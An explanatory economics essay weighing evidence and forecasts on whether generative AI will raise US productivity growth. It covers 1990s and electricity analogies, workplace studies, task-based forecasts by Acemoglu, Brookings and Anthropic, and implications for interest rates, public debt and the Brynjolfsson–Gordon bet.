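According to Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026), Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, asked in May 2026 whether the economy was more like 1995, when few people had noticed the productivity surge, or 1999, when everyone was celebrating it. In the mid-1990s businesses could produce more than most people realized, so the economy grew quickly without much inflation. Alan Greenspan, then the Fed chair, saw this early and resisted calls for higher interest rates. By 1999 investment and share prices were soaring in expectation of further gains, and the Fed raised rates.

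Goolsbee warned that people may spend the gains before they arrive. Building a data center can push up the price of air-conditioning contractors, for example, or an investor who has made money on Nvidia shares might buy a boat. Demand rises immediately, while the extra output comes later, if at all. Unless higher interest rates restrain spending, prices rise. "The bigger the hype, the more rates would need to rise", he said in remarks quoted by Kitco (2026). Similarly, the JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli said in Axios in 2023 that people who expect their income to grow by 4% a year instead of 2% will want to spend more now, even though society can only spend what it currently produces.

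Goolsbee was arguing against the view of Kevin Warsh, who was about to become Fed chair, that AI would raise supply and so justify low rates. Later that month, Reuters reported that Goolsbee thought a supply shock, such as a rise in oil prices, would make the problem worse.

The economy of 2026 resembles that of 1999 more in expectations than in results. By 1999 the productivity boom was well established in the data, whereas AI's contribution in 2026 is still in dispute. That makes Goolsbee's concern about inflation more serious, because spending may be further ahead of output. But his argument holds equally well if the expectations prove wrong, so high share prices are no better evidence of a productivity boom than investment totals are.

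In January 2026 Axios suggested 2002 as another possible parallel. Productivity grew 3% in 2002, but employers shed about 400,000 jobs and unemployment averaged 5.8%. If output per hour rises by 3% and demand for what businesses produce rises by only 2%, they need about 1% fewer hours of work. The job market was also weak in 2025, but employers still added some jobs. The productivity growth of 2002 came after the dot-com crash, so such growth can outlast a collapse in technology shares.

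### What a delay can prove

AI's effect on productivity should be hard to see at first if AI is going to transform the economy as electricity did, but also if it is going to disappoint. A slow start is therefore weak evidence either way. If anything, it counts slightly against AI, because some successful technologies raise productivity quickly and useless ones never do.

David set similar limits on his own comparison. He wrote in 2000 that the history of electricity could show that it was too soon in 1990 to be disappointed by computers, but not that a surge must follow. He had found two nearly equal growth rates. The share of factory power that came from the motors driving tools and machinery grew by 26.2% a year between 1899 and 1914, and the share of equipment services that came from computers grew by 26.4% a year between 1979 and 1997. He warned that such resemblances are more likely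 than not to be coincidence.

The comparison also gives no firm date for a payoff. The surge of the mid-1990s came about 25 years after the first microprocessors. Counting 25 years from the release of ChatGPT gives 2047, while counting from the machine learning systems of the early 2010s gives the late 2030s. If the takeoff is faster this time, as Brynjolfsson argues, either date would come sooner, but by an unknown amount.

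The comparison is also selective. Economists compare AI with electricity and computers because those technologies succeeded. David mentions the early atomic age, with its promise of power "too cheap to meter", but few people use nuclear energy as a model for AI. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) points out that productivity growth stayed modest while smartphones, cloud computing and machine learning matured, and says this should temper hopes of another boom. Estimating AI's chances from history would require including the technologies that disappointed.

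The more specific parallels with the 1990s are suggestive at best. In a San Francisco Fed letter, *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, Abdelrahman and Foerster (2026) find no strong evidence yet of a high-growth era in either labor productivity or TFP. They do see a resemblance to the mixed signals early in the 1990s surge, when labor productivity also accelerated before TFP, and consider it a reason for cautious optimism. But the 1990s surge is a single precedent, and economists recognized it only when it was well under way.

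### Light bulbs, dynamos and microscopes

Even if AI clearly speeds up productivity growth, the effect might not last. Baily and colleagues distinguish inventions that raise the level of productivity once from those that keep raising it. The light bulb let people see what they were doing and work more safely, but once every workplace had one, the gains stopped. If an AI tool raises output per hour by 5% and takes ten years to spread, it adds about half a percentage point to annual growth for a decade and nothing afterward.

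The dynamo had a longer effect because it kept improving and led to further inventions, including the redesigned factory. Each improvement and invention brought a temporary gain, and these gains overlapped. The microscope is a different kind of invention. It makes research itself more productive, so it can raise growth for as long as researchers keep finding uses for it.

Baily and colleagues think generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope. In September 2025 they called the evidence for this "substantial", but in the version published in spring 2026 they called it "suggestive". The evidence of continuing improvement is strong. A $299 graphics chip in 2024 could do about 50 times as many calculations per second as a $349 chip in 2007. The evidence of further inventions is less convincing, because many of their examples, such as ChatGPT and coding assistants, are AI products,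 which are closer to better motors than to redesigned factories.

Productivity statistics alone could not show for years whether generative AI is more like the light bulb or the dynamo, because both kinds of technology raise growth while they are spreading. The difference appears only once most workplaces have the technology, when growth falls back if it is like the light bulb and continues if it is like the dynamo.

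## From workplace studies to forecasts for the whole economy

Because national statistics cannot yet isolate AI's effect, many forecasters estimate how much AI helps with particular kinds of work, then multiply by the share of the economy that does such work. The July 2023 Axios article contained both steps. It cited a customer support center where workers with an AI assistant produced 14% more per hour, and it included a calculation that AI could eventually raise productivity across the economy by 18%.

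### The customer support study and later evidence

The 14% comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), a workplace study that appeared within six months of ChatGPT's release. The study used data on 5,179 technical support agents. About 1,300 of them received a language-model assistant that helped them in real time, according to NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*. Agents got the tool at different times, so the economists could compare those who had it with those who did not.

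They measured output as the number of customer issues an agent resolved per hour. It rose by 14% on average and by 34% among new and low-skilled agents, probably because the assistant passed on the habits of the best agents. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the final version of the study, puts the average at 15%. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

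Customer support is easier to measure than most office work, but even there, agents can close more chats per hour without solving more problems, in which case their output has not risen much. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, where an AI tool shortened chats and raised customers' ratings. However, the tool did not reduce the number of customers who came back within three days, and it disrupted the work of the top performers.

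If AI makes workers much more productive, their employers might pay them more or need fewer hours from them. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) looked for such changes in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations where chatbots should matter most, including software developers, accountants and teachers, and linked the answers to official monthly records. They compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release. By December 2024, the average effects on pay and hours were close to zero, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 2%. The result held even for people who used chatbots daily and reported large benefits.

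The workers may still have become more productive. The two economists had financial data on firms only up to 2022, so they could not measure output after ChatGPT arrived. A lawyer who drafts 10% more contracts in the same week for the same salary would show no effect in their data. But some gains might disappear because of how workers use the time they save. In the economists' survey, 85% of users put that time into other tasks, some of which existed only because of AI. About 35% of the new AI-related work was checking chatbot output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and many teachers now had to detect homework written with AI.

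For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or just under half a percentage point a year. These are opinions, but executives can see their own firm's sales and costs.

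### How Axios got to 18%

The calculation in Axios does not use the 14% figure. It supposes that AI makes all cognitive work, meaning work with words, numbers and ideas, 30% more productive. If such work accounts for 60% of all labor, overall productivity rises by 0.30 × 0.60, or 18%. Over ten years, that comes to

$$1.18^{0.1} - 1 \approx 1.7\%$$

a year. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes economic forecasts for Congress, was then projecting 1.5% a year, so the extra growth would have more than doubled the rate, to about 3.2%.

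The numbers match an example in *Machines of mind*, a Brookings Institution paper by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023). The three economists offered the 30% as an illustration, not a measurement. They multiplied it by 60% using Hulten's theorem, which holds that in competitive markets a productivity gain in one part of the economy raises total output by the gain times that part's share of the economy. They allowed "a decade or two" for the gain to arrive. Over twenty years, an 18% gain would add only about 0.8 percentage points a year.

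In the Brookings paper, the 60% is cognitive work's share of everything the economy produces, while Axios described it as a share of labor. Workers receive only about 60% of national income, so if cognitive work is 60% of labor, it is about 36% of the economy, and the gain falls from 18% to 11%, or about 1 point a year. Output per hour could still rise by 18% in the long run if firms bought more equipment as their workers became more productive, but that extra equipment, known as capital deepening, would account for the gain beyond 11%.

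### Acemoglu's much smaller number

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, used a similar multiplication to forecast that AI would raise TFP by only about 0.7% over ten years. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists his inputs. He assumed that AI could affect 20% of tasks, weighted by their share of GDP, and that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. AI would save 27% of labor costs on those tasks. Labor accounts for 53.5% of the value added, so the total saving would be about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives roughly 0.7%, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

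Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula in 2024 and got a gain ten times as large. In a 2026 working paper from the AI developer Anthropic, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues used a related formula for three scenarios up to 2030.

| Forecast | Tasks AI could affect | Share of those where firms use it | Cost saving | Labor's share | TFP gain |
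|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.7% in 10 years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% in 10 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 26% | 60% | 0.7% in 6 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 36% | 60% | 3.1% in 6 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 55% | 60% | 13.4% in 6 years |

(Korinek and colleagues state savings as logarithms. The table converts them to percentages, so multiplying across those rows gives less than the published gain.)

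Acemoglu and the Brookings economists roughly agree on how much AI helps when people use it, but disagree about how much of the economy it will affect. In the Brookings example, workers produce 30% more per hour, so each piece of work takes 23% less time. Acemoglu assumes a saving of 27%, based on early workplace experiments, including the customer support study. The Brookings example applies its saving to all cognitive work, while Acemoglu applies his to less than a twentieth of tasks. He assumes firms will find it profitable to use AI for only 23% of the tasks it could affect, a figure from research on computer vision, which may be a poor guide to what chatbots cost firms.

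Acemoglu's 0.7% also omits gains from new tasks and from faster research. The Danish survey shows that new tasks do appear, though monitoring chatbots is not obviously a gain. Faster research could matter more. Baily and colleagues suppose that AI makes the people who produce innovations 20% more productive, which raises productivity growth from 2% to 2.4% a year. After a decade the economy would be about 4% larger than otherwise (they say 5%), and the gap would keep growing. Carollo and colleagues think AI already appears to be speeding up research and development, and cite the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about how fluids flow. But a proof alone does not raise output per hour, and even a useful discovery takes time to reach factories and offices.

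### Goldman Sachs and other forecasts

Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that generative AI could raise global GDP by 7%. The Brookings economists called that estimate reasonable, but Axios did not include it in the July 2023 article. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reported for Fortune that the bank now expects AI to eventually raise productivity in the United States and other developed economies by 15%. If that took ten years, AI would add 1.4 points a year to productivity growth, close to the Axios calculation and twenty times Acemoglu's figure.

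Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) starts from Acemoglu's method but assumes that AI will affect more occupations. It also adds an adoption timetable based on how quickly businesses took up the commercial web and cloud computing. It forecasts that AI will raise productivity about 1.5% by 2035, more than twice Acemoglu's gain but a tenth of Goldman's.

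Irwin's colleague Courtenay Brown covered the Anthropic scenarios for Axios in *How AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Brown reports that GDP in 2030 would be 1.6% larger than without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3% larger in the substantial one and 32% larger in the extreme one. Anthropic sells AI and has an interest in how large people think AI's effects will be, but its modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's forecast, with about the same TFP gain in six years instead of ten. Anthropic's economists told Brown that the next year or two could show which path the economy is on.

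### How many people use AI, and how often

Lichtenberg (2026) reported in December, in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, that a quarter of American workplaces use AI, according to Census Bureau data. The share is above 60% in computing and publishing. In a Gallup survey described by Kemp (2026) in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, 53% of employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. Chalfant (2026), in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, reports that 28% use it at least once a week. Executives also use it lightly, averaging 1.5 hours a week in the international survey.

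These figures help to reconcile large gains for some users with a small effect on the national average. Suppose that AI helps daily users with a quarter of their work and makes them 30% more productive at it, while everyone else gains nothing. National productivity then rises by

$$0.16 \times 0.25 \times 0.30 = 1.2\%$$

That is 0.3 percentage points a year over the four years since ChatGPT's release. The Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its growth rate for a single quarter of 2025 by three times as much. The true effect could be larger if daily users earn more than average, because their work then counts for more, or smaller if they spend the time they save on checking what the AI has written.

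Productivity growth also depends on how quickly use spreads, not on how common it already is. If the share of daily users rose from 16% to 20% in a year, the increase would add another 0.3 points to growth under the same assumptions.

### What more capable agents would change

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could raise all the inputs at once. A chatbot might help a lawyer draft a letter, but an agent could work through an entire case file. AI would then affect more tasks and save more on each, and more firms would find it worth paying for. Because forecasters multiply these inputs, moderate changes in each have a large combined effect. Doubling Acemoglu's first three inputs would raise his forecast eightfold, to 5.3%. In the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, no input rises more than threefold from the modest case to the extreme one, but the TFP gain rises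 about twentyfold.

Studies of chatbots may therefore be of little use for predicting the next few years. The Danish data end in December 2024, and even the March 2026 survey of executives covered a period when most firms had barely tried agents. Software developers have seen the fastest change, and Carollo and colleagues cite evidence that new models can complete increasingly long programming tasks.

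But the tasks that AI cannot do will limit the gains. Suppose AI takes over 30% of the hours in a job, at no cost, and a person still has to do the other 70%. Output per hour rises by 43%, and further improvement in the automated part cannot raise it more. This is one reason to doubt that growth will keep pace with the abilities of AI. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, believe an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but consider GDP growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline. In the extreme Anthropic scenario, by contrast, growth reaches 15% a year by 2030.

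### Interest rates, inflation and public debt

In the 2023 article, Axios expected a productivity boom to bring higher real interest rates (rates minus inflation), because rates would have to rise to restrain the early spending that Feroli of JPMorgan predicted.

He also thought inflation could fall in the short run, because businesses would be able to produce more before demand caught up. Axios gave the late 1990s, the growth of trade with China in the 2000s and the shale gas boom of the 2010s as precedents. Higher real rates and lower expected inflation would push the interest rates borrowers pay in opposite directions. If real rates rose by one percentage point and expected inflation fell by one point, a mortgage would cost about the same. The fall in inflation also depends on output rising before spending does, and Goolsbee doubts that it would.

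Faster growth would also help the federal budget, since a larger economy yields more tax revenue and makes a given debt easier to carry. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) covered modeling by the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, in which productivity grows by 2.5% a year for five years. If the economy stays at full employment, the deficit in 2035 is 3.7% of GDP instead of 6.2%, and the national debt is about 100% of GDP, roughly its current level, instead of 118%.

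The improvement is smaller if AI pushes people out of the workforce. If the government pays each displaced worker $5,500 a year, about the level of unemployment benefits, debt reaches 108% of GDP. If it pays $42,000, about the average value of retirement benefits, debt reaches 112%. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab, told Axios that looking only at productivity can give "an overly rosy view". These scenarios are not forecasts, but the first does not require an extraordinary boom, since productivity has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022. The same growth from a source other than AI would help the budget in much the same way.

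### The Brynjolfsson–Gordon bet

Brynjolfsson has a public bet with Robert Gordon, a Northwestern University economist who has long argued that recent inventions matter less than those of a century ago. Brynjolfsson wins if labor productivity in American nonfarm businesses grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from 2020 to 2029.

Brynjolfsson is ahead in the bet. Productivity growth averaged about 2.2% a year from the end of 2019 to the end of 2025, so about 1.2% a year for the remaining four years would be enough for him to win. He could do so without any help from AI, because the 1.8% threshold is below the average since 1947, and the ten-year period began almost three years before ChatGPT and includes the distortions of the pandemic. Even with large gains from AI, Gordon could win if a deep recession cut output faster than hours, or if the statistics missed improvements in services.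 If AI added half a percentage point to annual growth from 2026 to 2029, it would raise the ten-year average by only 0.2 points.
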